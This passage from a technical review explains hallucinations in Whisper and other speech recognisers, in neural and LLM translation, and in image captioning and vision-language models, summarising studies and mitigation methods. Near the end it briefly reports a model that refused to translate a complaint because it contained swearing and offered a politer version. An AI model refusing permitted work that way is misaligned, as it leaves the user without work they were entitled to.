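Most people use speech recognisers on speech, where invented text is rarer and harder to spot. Koenecke and colleagues studied such inventions in 2023 using AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and with a control group. Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke. The interviewees talked about their lives, retold fairy tales such as Cinderella and described pictures. The researchers cut the interviews of 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group.

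The researchers ran every segment through Whisper in April and again in May. They flagged segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more words than the human transcriber. They then reviewed the flagged segments by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187, or 1.4% of all segments. Of the 374 transcripts of these 187 segments, 312 contained a hallucination, so 125 segments had hallucinations in both runs and 62 in only one.

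This method misses any invented text that is the same in both runs, as Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge, so 1.4% is probably an undercount. It also removes the most repetitive errors from the sample. In the recordings without speech, two phrases made up 35% of the hallucinations, and phrases that common could easily appear in both runs. The interview study is therefore unreliable for measuring how concentrated Whisper's errors are, although it is a good source of the longer and more varied ones.

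Koenecke and colleagues sorted the 312 transcripts by the harm they might do:

| Category | Share | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 19% | Physical violence or death, sexual content, stereotypes about groups | "The others sat next to her and fondled her." |
| False associations | 13% | Invented names, places, relationships or health conditions | "That's my daughter." |
| False authority | 8% | Language of video presenters, thanks to viewers, website links | "Thank you for watching!" |
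| Any of these | 38% | | |

The shares add up to 40% rather than 38% because a few transcripts belong to more than one category. Most of the other 62% contain less directly harmful errors, such as a phrase repeated over and over. The researchers applied these categories only to the hallucinations, so the shares don't show that hallucinations are disproportionately harmful.

The first two examples in the table follow the same spoken sentence, in which a girl asks her father to rescue a cat from a tree. They differ greatly in severity, but both continue a story about a girl and her family. Many of the other inventions also relate to the topic of the speech. For instance, after a speaker mentioned a rescuer who might be a firefighter, Whisper added a worker who had suffered "critical shock". The model seems to continue the theme of whatever speech is present, as in the peanut-butter recording,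 and it produces mostly stock phrases when there is none.

Both kinds appear in *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?* (Dolev, Lutz and Aepli, 2024), which tested Whisper large-v3 on sixteen recordings from mock clinical interviews, each about two minutes long. Four of the transcripts contained an invented sentence. In one, the interviewee described her mother's death, and Whisper added a German sentence about "My wife, whom I loved so much". Another transcript ended with a subtitle credit naming a real person, which Dolev and colleagues attribute to subtitles in the training data.

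### Pauses and aphasia

In Koenecke and colleagues' study, 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia led to hallucinations, compared with 1.2% in the control group. The gap was slightly larger, 1.8% against 1.1%, among speakers matched on age, education and other characteristics. The researchers suspected that the cause was pauses, which are common in the speech of people with aphasia. On average, a voice detector found no speech in 41% of the duration of their segments, compared with 15% for the control group.

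Within each group, though, the segments with hallucinations had only slightly more silence than the others: 42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for the control group. Koenecke and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Going by its coefficients, the 26-point difference in silence between the groups raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. But hallucinations were more likely in segments with more words, and speakers with aphasia said about four fewer words per segment, which lowers the odds by about 20%.

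These two effects nearly cancel, so pauses may explain less of the gap between the groups than the averages suggest. In the regression, having aphasia also separately raises the odds by about 44%. The evidence for this effect is weak (p < 0.1), and the effect could reflect unclear pronunciation or anything else not included in the regression.

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. They had chosen these segments because Whisper had failed on them, so some improvement was likely even if Whisper had not changed. But 83% of the segments' earlier transcripts had contained hallucinations, so most of the improvement was probably real. The researchers credit an update to Whisper in late November. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API*, OpenAI reports that its December 2025 gpt-4o-mini-transcribe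 model produced 89% fewer hallucinations than the original Whisper service.

### Training Whisper to write nothing

The downloadable versions of Whisper remain in wide use, and they still write over silence. Zolkepli tested several of them on silence (recordings of an empty room's background noise), music, and other sounds with no voice. He also measured how often each model could transcribe common hallucinated phrases when a synthetic voice actually spoke them. Two of OpenAI's models and a Malaysian adaptation of one of them gave these results:

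| Model | Words written over silence (42 clips) | Over music (600 clips) | Over other sounds (1,168 clips) | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malaysian version of turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

The two OpenAI models wrote at least a punctuation mark for every clip. These rates are far above the 40.3% that Barański and colleagues found for large-v3. Settings probably explain much of the difference, and a hallucination rate for Whisper is hard to interpret without knowing them. Whisper estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and its standard software can discard the text when this probability is above a threshold. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9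 increased large-v3's hallucination rate on one sound collection from 21% to 68%. Zolkepli points out that some popular software for running Whisper omits this filter.

The developers of the Malaysian version had included recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts, in its training data. Other developers do the same, as *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) reports for Nvidia's Canary-1B-v2. The Malaysian model seems to have learned to return empty transcripts too often. It recovered only 41% of the spoken phrases, and it returned nothing for 58% of the clips in which a speaker repeated a word or phrase. In Bayesian terms, the training seems to have raised the prior probability of an empty transcript without making the model much better at using the evidence in the audio. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recordings without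 speech, however, because the developers had also specialised the model in Malay, while the phrases came from 83 languages.

Zolkepli's own experiment is better controlled. He started from a list of 40,891 hallucinated phrases in 100 languages, about three-quarters of them from Barański and colleagues' results. This list has the same long tail. Of the 39,476 entries he considered for recording, 35,594 had appeared only once, and most of those were fragments of five words or more. He kept the 3,882 that had appeared at least twice and made clips of them with text-to-speech software.

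He then retrained large-v3 in 33 configurations on each of two training sets. The first consisted mainly of recordings without speech, with some ordinary speech. The second also included 22,845 clips of the phrases being spoken, so it trained the model to transcribe them when someone said them as well as to leave them out when no one did.

Models that were retrained without the phrases and remained accurate on English speech still wrote words for 80% to 98% of real recordings that contained no voice. They also recovered at most 60% of the spoken phrases, compared with 70% before retraining. Adding the phrases made the models write less for recordings without a voice in 31 of the 33 pairs and recover more of the spoken phrases in 32. In the other two pairs, the model trained without the phrases wrote less for these recordings but recovered only 51% and 29% of the phrases.

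The best model wrote words over one of the 42 silent clips, compared with 26 for large-v3. On the real voiceless recordings, its rate was 48%, down from nearly 100%, and it recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. Its word error rate on clear English speech rose slightly, from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its accuracy across 58 languages fell.

It is less clear why the phrases helped. Adding them also cut the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%, so adding other speech might have had some of the same effect. Zolkepli considers this change part of how the method works, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the particular phrases. Since text-to-speech software produced both the training and test phrases, some of the improvement in recovery may be specific to synthetic voices.

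### Editing the network's activity

Another repair leaves the model's weights alone. The researchers behind *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* played 1,200 environmental sounds to Whisper and recorded the activity in its decoder. They subtracted the activity for sounds that produced an empty transcript from the activity for sounds that produced text, then found the few directions that accounted for most of the difference. During transcription, they remove the part of the activity that lies along those directions:

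$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(hB^\top)B$$

Here $h$ is the activity of one decoder layer as a row of numbers, the rows of $B$ are the directions, and $\alpha$ sets how much to remove. In large-v3, removing four directions completely ($\alpha = 1$) raises the model's estimate that there is no speech, so the standard filter discards more of the invented text.

Across three sizes of Whisper and three sound collections, the average hallucination rate fell from 31.3% to 2.4%. But large-v3 now discarded 10.5% of clear English speech as non-speech. A second version makes the change only when Whisper's output already indicates that there may be no speech. With this version, the average hallucination rate was 3.7%, and large-v3 discarded 2.9% of the clear speech. The word error rate on that speech rose from 4.1% to 6.2%, probably in large part because of the discarded sentences.

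The directions came from one sound collection but also worked on the two others, so Whisper's decoder seems to have a fairly general internal signal for writing over non-speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found a similar signal in the encoder, before any text exists. Changing the encoder's activity cut large-v3's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%. As with the abstention signals in chatbots, the network seems to hold useful information that often fails to prevent output. But both methods target whether Whisper writes anything and reveal little about why it writes "thank you" rather than something else.

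### Other speech recognisers

Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable hallucinations in transcripts from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Rev AI, and they concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they compared the services only on the 187 segments where Whisper had hallucinated. A service that hallucinated on 1.4% of segments, independently of Whisper, would have about a 7% chance of showing no hallucinations in these 187. If its rate were 0.4%, the chance would be nearly half. The result is therefore decent evidence that the other services hallucinated less often than Whisper, but it doesn't rule out occasional hallucinations.

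Later tests found that many other systems do hallucinate. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models: three standard versions of Whisper, a modified version, and three Nvidia models named Canary-1B, Canary-1B-Flash and Parakeet. Human annotators listened to 3,611 short clips from companies' earnings calls and marked any text that didn't correspond to a sound in the recording. Each model hallucinated on between 21% and 44% of the clips. These rates are much higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers picked clips on which the models disagreed strongly.

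Hallucinations also concentrate on a few phrases in models other than Whisper. On average, a model's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its hallucinations. The share ranged from 34% for Canary-1B-Flash to 83% for Parakeet. "Thank you", "okay", "ahead" and "question" appeared on every model's list. The last two probably come from expressions such as "go ahead" and "next question", which are common on earnings calls, so even these short hallucinations may partly reflect the setting.

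Chinese systems have also failed on noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 1,000 clips that contained either no speech or speech too faint to transcribe. (The title refers to whispered speech, not to OpenAI's model.) Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the clips, Fun-ASR for 29.3%, and the paper's own system for 4.5%. That system has an added component that learns to estimate how unclear the signal is, partly by trying to predict vocal pitch, which noise and whispering both lack. The decoder then gives less weight to the unclear moments. The system was also accurate on ordinary speech, so it didn't reduce these errors simply by leaving speech out. But its training data included 200 hours of pure noise, which may account for some of the improvement.

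The type of error depends on the system's design. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested speech recognition models on recordings with 30% of the audio masked. Whisper-small inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops. A model based on Qwen3 inserted 1,353, of which 3% were repetition. Most of its insertions completed a sentence grammatically or substituted different content. IBM's Granite-Speech also has a large language model as its decoder but looped much more like Whisper, so having such a decoder doesn't determine which kind of error will appear. The study links the difference to how strongly a system compresses the audio before the decoder receives it.

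Systems without a text-generating decoder have less of a language prior to fall back on, so they might invent less. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed et al., 2025) compared 20 models on speech from courts, medical consultations, meetings and other settings, using GPT-4o mini to judge which transcripts contained hallucinations. Two models without such a decoder, wav2vec2 and HuBERT, had the fewest hallucinations relative to their word error rates on several datasets, but they made more errors overall. On the medical consultations, the judge found hallucinations in 13.7% of wav2vec2's transcripts and 4.5% of large-v3's. Some of the difference may come from the judge, which agreed only moderately well with human annotators and could have mistaken badly garbled words for inventions.

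Atwany and colleagues also found that larger versions of Whisper generally hallucinated less on speech, though the gains diminished as size increased. A larger model can hallucinate more on sounds without speech. In the projection study, the unmodified large-v3 wrote text for 76% of a collection of urban sounds, while Whisper-small did so for 12%.

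## Translation: memorised phrases that replace the source

A source text that means nothing is the nearest equivalent in translation of a recording without speech. *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (Kelleher, 2018) reported in July 2018 that Google Translate was producing English prophecies when people entered nonsense and chose a source language such as Hawaiian. In examples from Motherboard, the word "dog" typed 19 times and translated from Maori became a warning about the end times and the return of Jesus. Strings of "ag" translated from Somali became text about cubits and the "sons of Gershon", which resembles verses in Exodus and Numbers.

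Two translation researchers told Motherboard that Google might have trained the system on the Bible, which exists in many languages that have little other translated text. Google declined to say whether it had, so this remains a plausible guess. Researchers who control the training data can get better evidence.

Most hallucinations by translation systems are of two types. A detached hallucination is a fluent translation that has little or nothing to do with the source sentence. An oscillatory hallucination, or looping, repeats the same word or phrase. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, give an example of each from German–English models they trained. A sentence about the need for rigorous checks became "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by a remark about the privilege of fighting. A sentence about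 a company or country producing 30 million pizzas became a ramble about the United States in which "has been in" occurs three times.

### Mismatched sentence pairs

A translation system learns from pairs of sentences that should mean the same thing. Developers collect many of these pairs automatically from the web, and some don't match. Raunak and colleagues tested whether particular kinds of mismatch lead to particular kinds of hallucination. They trained one small model on 160,000 German–English pairs and four others on the same pairs plus 21,000 mismatched ones, about 12% of the total. They then gave each model the same 21 German sentences. The last column shows what the models made of a sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future:

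| Mismatched pairs added | Hallucinations on the 21 sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | A correct translation |
| 21,000 German sentences, each with a different unrelated English sentence | 7, with no loops or copies | "the us, in particular, is not alone" |
| 21,000 German sentences that share just 21 unrelated English sentences | 9, of which 8 are exact copies of English training sentences | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this" |
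| The 21 test sentences, 1,000 times each, with a different unrelated English sentence every time | 16 loops | "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" |
| The 21 test sentences, 1,000 times each, with the same unrelated English sentence every time | 21, all exact copies | "that is what she said" |

The last model only reproduced what it had learned. The copies in the third row are more informative because that model had never seen the 21 German sentences. The repetition gave a few English sentences a high prior probability, and pairing them with varied German sentences made the model's output depend very little on the source.

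The loops probably have a different cause. A model trained on 1,000 unrelated translations of one sentence gets no evidence favouring any of them, so its best prediction for each next word is whatever is common in English generally. This is likely to produce strings of common words such as "has been in the". Raunak and colleagues give a less specific explanation, that the contradictory examples make the decoder unstable.

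With only 21 test sentences, the exact counts mean little, and the effects were weaker from English into German, where the corresponding models produced 2 copies and 10 loops. But the mismatched pairs hardly affected BLEU, the usual measure of quality, which scores overlap with human translations, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would have missed the problem. On an ordinary test set, the German–English models scored between 33.26 and 34.03, compared with 33.65 for the model trained on clean data.

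Hallucinations can also spread from one model to another through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. Raunak and colleagues had their models retranslate the original training sentences, as a developer would to create data for distillation. They then searched automatically for translations that fit their source poorly and appeared for several different sources. The search found 41 in the original data, 120 in the clean model's translations and 688 in those of the model trained on 21 repeated English sentences. Because the search relied on repetition, it would miss more varied hallucinations.

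*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that smaller models translating into languages with little training data seemed to hallucinate less if they had learned from randomly sampled translations instead of only the most probable ones. Sampling made little difference for translation into English.

### Memorised sentences that break easily

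A model can also memorise a correct but unusual pair. To measure memorisation, Raunak and colleagues trained ten models on random subsets of the data. A sentence's memorisation value is the average quality of its translation by models trained on the pair, minus the average for models that were not. One of the highest values, 0.94, is for a line of repeated "mjam" whose translation is repeated "gobble", which a model is unlikely to produce without training on that pair.

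The researchers then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 others, and added a common word to the start of each, trying 30 different words. They counted a hallucination if the model had translated the original sentence acceptably but the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one. This happened at least once for 51 of the memorised sentences and for only one of the others. When they calculated memorisation using only exact matches with the human translation, the figures were 8 and 4.

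In this experiment, the memorised translation disappeared when the input changed slightly. The model had apparently learned to link one exact input to one exact output, with little general ability to translate sentences of that kind. The experiment doesn't show where the replacement text came from. The evidence for copying comes from the repeated English sentences in the other experiment.

### More than 100 translation directions

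Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, looked for the same problems in systems that people actually used. They tested Meta's M2M-100 models, which learned from 7.5 billion sentences of web text, and SMaLL100, a smaller model distilled from the largest of them. The tests covered more than 100 translation directions. These are the hallucination rates for Wikipedia sentences translated between English and 32 other languages, grouped by how much translated text exists for each language:

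| Model | Low-resource languages, average | Low-resource languages, median | High-resource languages, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, 418 million parameters | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.025% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.010% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0% |
| SMaLL100, 330 million | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.005% |

The medians are far below the averages, so a few languages with very high rates account for much of the hallucination. In a separate test on language pairs that exclude English, the 1.2-billion-parameter model hallucinated on nearly half of its translations from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to Zulu. Detached hallucinations were more common in low-resource languages, while loops were the main type in other languages.

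Toxic text appeared mainly in translations from English into low-resource languages, and more than one in eight Tamil hallucinations contained it. The same toxic phrases recurred for different source sentences and in different models. SMaLL100, for example, reproduced toxic phrases from its teacher model. Larger models didn't necessarily produce fewer of these phrases. When Guerreiro and colleagues searched the web-crawled text behind the training data, they found translations that exactly matched the toxic hallucinations.

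This closely resembles the experiment with repeated English sentences. The exact matches are strong evidence of where the phrases came from, although nobody retrained the models without those phrases to see whether they would stop appearing. The one-in-eight figure is less certain because it relies on finding listed words in the text. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) left Tamil out of their own study, *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, because they couldn't separate its words reliably enough for this method.

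Guerreiro and colleagues also tested whether one model could correct another's hallucinations. Switching models within the M2M family fixed loops more often than detached hallucinations, as expected if the detached text came from shared training data. Switching to a system outside the family, such as Meta's later NLLB model, improved the translations much more.

Guerreiro and colleagues found more hallucinations in translation out of English than into it, at 4.1% against 2.3% for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's explanation in *Fact over Fiction* (2026) would predict the opposite, since they suggest that a system's strong command of English lets it write plausible text unrelated to a Sinhala source. A prior learned from a small, noisy collection may be more dangerous than one learned from a large collection, because a few bad sentences make up a larger share of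 the training text.

Dedicated translation systems still differ widely in how often they appear to hallucinate. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke had eight of them translate 1,485 Sinhala sentences into English, then ran an automatic hallucination detector on the results. It flagged 3.4% of the translations from the smaller of two NLLB models and 29% of those from OPUS-MT, an open-source system. These flags are unconfirmed. In an earlier test on artificial data, the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of correct translations, so false alarms alone could explain NLLB's figure. They could explain OPUS-MT's only if the detector is much less accurate on real translations.

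### How much of a translation comes from the source

A method called ALTI+ estimates how much the source sentence and the words already written each contribute to the next word of a translation. For each layer of the network, it measures how much each token contributes to the layer's output, then combines these measurements to trace a prediction back to the original tokens. The source contribution to the output token at step $t$ is

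$$C_t = \sum_{s=1}^{|S|} r_{t,s}$$

where $r_{t,s}$ is the contribution of source token $s$ and $|S|$ is the number of source tokens. The remainder comes from the translation so far. A low source contribution suggests that the model is continuing its own text and largely ignoring the sentence it should translate.

Guerreiro and colleagues used ALTI+, which measures source contribution, to find detached hallucinations, so their results can't also show that such hallucinations have low source contributions. But they cite an earlier test in which ALTI+ scores clearly separated hallucinations labelled by human annotators from other translations. Their more informative finding is that the M2M models relied less on the source in low-resource languages, while SMaLL100 relied on it about equally at all resource levels.

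SMaLL100 hallucinated less than the M2M models. It has only 3 decoder layers, compared with their 12, and Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that this makes it depend more on the encoder's representation of the source. Its training data also gave every language pair equal weight, which could explain some of the difference. Its lower hallucination rate did not always mean better translations, since a system can follow the source closely and still mistranslate it.

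Costa-jussà and colleagues used ALTI+ to study added toxicity, meaning toxic language in the translation of a non-toxic sentence. They had an NLLB model translate 472,991 English sentences about people into 164 languages. The sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", came from filling templates with different nouns and descriptions. Between 0% and 5% of the translations contained added toxicity, depending on the language. Among the types of description, nonsense words had the highest rate, 3.0%, and they give the model the least to translate.

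Some of the toxic words were probably hallucinations, such as a vulgar word in the French translation of "I love being chubby" that matched nothing in the English. Others were mistranslations, as when "gangly" became a Catalan insult. If hallucination caused most added toxicity, toxic words should have much lower source contributions than other words. Among words that translated a description, the source contribution averaged 40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for the rest. This difference is tiny, though it was statistically significant in 84% of the languages with added toxicity.

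A low source contribution was somewhat more useful for finding toxic translations when combined with instability, which the researchers measured by how much the translation of a description changed when they swapped the noun. Translations with both signs made up 11% of the total and 22% of the toxic ones, so checking only those would miss more than three-quarters of the toxic translations.

### Translation by large language models

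Large language models make different errors. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues made small changes to English sentences, such as adding spelling mistakes, and had ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) translate them into 31 languages. It rarely hallucinated. When it did, it often used the wrong language, added text or failed to translate. In one case it replied that there was "no way to translate" an English sentence into Vietnamese. Most of these errors disappeared when the researchers asked again, so the model was not bound to produce them.

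The comparison with M2M is somewhat unfair, however. ChatGPT chose its words partly at random, so its first answer could have been unlucky, while the M2M models used beam search, which gives the same output every time. Guerreiro and colleagues also couldn't apply ALTI+ to ChatGPT, so they have no comparable figures for its detached hallucinations on unaltered sentences.

In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) ran a larger test on ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Meta's Llama 2. They had it translate about 470,000 English news sentences into each of five languages and flagged translations whose meaning seemed far from the source. The average share flagged was 0.127%, ranging from 0.01% for German to 0.46% for Chinese, compared with 1.74% for an NLLB model on the same sentences.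 Loops made up 58% to 86% of ALMA's hallucinations, depending on the language.

The English sentences that led to hallucinations mostly differed from one target language to another. In one set of sentences, 202 led to hallucinations in Czech and 2,178 in Chinese, but only 17 did so in both. We would expect more overlap if some sentences were simply hard to translate into any language. Tang and colleagues conclude that no strong pattern in the source sentences triggers hallucinations across languages.

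That conclusion goes a little too far. With hallucinations this rare, chance alone would produce about one sentence in common between Czech and Chinese. Across all ten pairs of languages, the overlap was roughly 10 to 150 times what chance would produce. The source sentence therefore matters, but its effect depends heavily on the target language. Quotation marks, for instance, had a statistically significant link with hallucinations in Chinese, Czech and Russian but not in German or Icelandic. (German had only about 40 hallucinations, too few to reveal a modest effect.)

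ALMA could nearly always translate the sentences on which it had failed. When Tang and colleagues sampled 40 new translations of each and kept the one closest in meaning to the source, they fixed 99.6% of the hallucinations on average. They then used pairs of repaired and hallucinated translations to retrain the model. Leaving out a weighting for how much the two differ in quality, the training minimises

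$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_p \mid x)}{\pi(y_d \mid x)}\right) - \log \pi(y_p \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the source, $y_p$ is the repaired translation, $y_d$ is the hallucinated one, and $\pi$ is the model's probability for each translation. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term widens the gap between the two translations' probabilities, and the second raises the repaired translation's probability.

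This training cut the average hallucination rate from 0.127% to 0.005%. With only the second term, the rate was 0.078%, so learning what to avoid seems to have mattered a lot. The first term alone reduced hallucinations in four languages but caused more than 80,000 in Russian. The full training also cut the rate by 89% in French, Italian and Spanish, which the retraining did not include, so the model must have learned something more general than avoiding particular wrong phrases.

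Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, searched for hallucinations in four commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max. Each translated about four million English sentences, divided among 11 languages. Linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, about one in every 3,000 translations. The linguists checked only translations that at least two of three AI judges had flagged, so the true number could be higher.

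Each model had its own typical error. About two-thirds of the hallucinations from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were in the wrong language, while 69% of Qwen's added new material. Chinese had the fewest hallucinations of any language (51), although it had been ALMA's worst language. The risk for a given language therefore seems to depend on the model.

Wu and colleagues then gave the English sentences behind these hallucinations to 17 models, including some that had not produced any of the original errors. GPT-4o hallucinated on 33.6% of the sentences. We can infer little from this about its reliability on ordinary text, because the researchers had selected sentences on which other models failed. But the rate is so far above one in 3,000 that a sentence and its target language together must predict hallucination fairly well, even for a different model. GPT-4o was also one of the judges that helped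 select the sentences, and AI judges scored the retest. By contrast, leading models didn't hallucinate at all on older benchmarks built from the failures of earlier translation systems.

Some translation failures suggest that a language model has switched to another task it learned in training. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) gives examples in which Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google chat model, replied to the text, elaborated on its topic or continued it instead of translating it. Strengthening a single feature of the network's internal activity corrected these errors. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe a model that refused to translate a complaint about a computer file because the complaint contained swearing, and offered to translate a politer version.

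The hardest errors to notice are small additions that suit the topic. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an English speaker said they had got a television box for upstairs, and the Chinese translation added that it was bought from Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Vasileva and Sim found a similar case in Dutch. The English sentence warned about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the translation attributed the programme to North Korea. News coverage makes this a likely guess, and it may be right, but if the speaker meant Iran, the translation names the wrong country in a sentence that reads naturally.

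## Image description: expected objects and numbers reported in place of what is shown

Image captioning models can describe things that the picture doesn't show. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a woman talking on a phone. One model's caption added that she was "sitting on a bench", but there was no bench.

They measured such errors with CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has one version for objects and one for sentences:

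$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{number of invented objects}}{\text{number of objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{number of captions with an invented object}}{\text{number of captions}}$$

The caption with the bench mentions three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), so its CHAIR$_i$ is 1/3. The measure covers 80 kinds of object in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with human captions. An object counts as present if the collection's labels list it or a human caption mentions it. Depending on the captioner, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the standard test contained an invented object.

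A captioning model can invent an object because it misreads the picture or because it follows habits of language. To separate these causes, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two more models. One used only the picture to predict which objects were in it, and the other used only the earlier words of the caption to rank the possible next words. For a picture without a fork, a captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". The picture-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the words-only model ranked "fork" first, so the fork probably came from language habits.

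They then removed parts of one captioner step by step, mostly parts that handle visual information. The share of captions with an invented object rose from 10.8% to as much as 25.7%. The versions that hallucinated more agreed more with the words-only model, and those that hallucinated less agreed more with the picture-only model. We would expect this if a model relies on its prior when the evidence is weak. But the agreement scores, as described, average over all the objects in a caption, not just the invented ones, so a captioner that names more real objects would agree more with the picture-only model anyway.

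The usual caption scores, which measure similarity to human captions, could be high despite these errors. CIDEr, one such score, was 0.87 for the caption with the bench and 0.54 for another captioner's correct caption. Captioners with better scores generally hallucinated less, but training directly for CIDEr often increased hallucination. For one captioner, it raised the CIDEr score by about 9% and the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

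### Objects that usually appear together

Many of the objects that captioning models invent suit the scene. Nearly all the models invented dining tables more often than any other object, frequently after the words "sitting" or "top". They tended to add a sink after "kitchen" and a laptop when the picture showed a cat. When the test pictures combined objects that never appeared together in the training captions, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 21.3% for another.

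Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, tried to reduce such errors by changing which objects appear together in the training captions. For example, in a caption about a person playing with a dog, they replaced the person with a fork. They also gave the captioning models a list of the objects in each picture. During testing, a separate object detector produced this list.

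The list alone cut the share of captions with an invented object from 10.1% to 6.4% for one captioner and from 9.1% to 7.1% for the other. Evening out the object pairs lowered these figures further, to 5.9% and 6.2%, but that is only about 25 and 45 fewer captions out of 5,000, and the changed captions were also simpler than the originals. Most of the improvement therefore came from the list, which gave the captioners better evidence about the picture.

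Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in newer systems. A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. They gave each description a co-occurrence score:

$$\text{CoScore} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{|S(o_i) \cap S(o_j)|}{|S(o_i)| + |S(o_j)|}$$

Here $o_i$ is an invented object, $o_j$ is any other object in the same description, and $S(o)$ is the set of descriptions that mention object $o$. Suppose 300 descriptions mention a fork, 500 mention a plate and 200 mention both. An invented fork in a description that also mentions a plate then adds 200/800, or 0.25, to the score.

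Zhou and colleagues used MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, to describe 5,000 MSCOCO pictures. Descriptions with invented objects tended to have higher scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula gives a score of zero to any description without an invented object. Even if the researchers scored those descriptions another way, the score is a sum over pairs of objects, so it grows with the number of objects mentioned. Comparing the invented objects with absent objects that the model didn't mention would be more informative.

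### Familiar pictures with one detail changed

In most photographs the expected answer is the right one, so a model can do well without using much detail from the image. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited familiar pictures to make the expected answer wrong. Their benchmark, VLMBias, has 1,392 images, including three sizes of each picture. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

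They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a set of 66 unaltered images. The table gives their average results on the benchmark. The bias rate is the share of answers that match the familiar answer when it is wrong:

| Subject | Change | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.1% | 94.1% |
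| Car and shoe logos | Parts added, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and Chinese chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | Drawing changed so that the usual answer is wrong | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |
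| Average | | 17.1% | 75.7% |

The averages understate the problem, because the illusion task uses yes-or-no questions and its results include unaltered illusions. Without that task, average accuracy is about 11% and the bias rate is about 80%. In the illusion task, the models answered correctly 78% of the time for the original illusions and 24% of the time for the altered ones.

These errors differ greatly from random miscounts, which would often be too high or fall on other numbers. They also recur. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude five times, on average about 93% of each model's answers to a question were the same. Perfect accuracy on the originals doesn't show that the models can count, since they could have answered from memory.

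The grids show that a misleading expectation can come from the rest of the picture rather than from training. Vo and colleagues made up the patterns themselves, yet 56% of the models' wrong answers matched what the surrounding cells would suggest.

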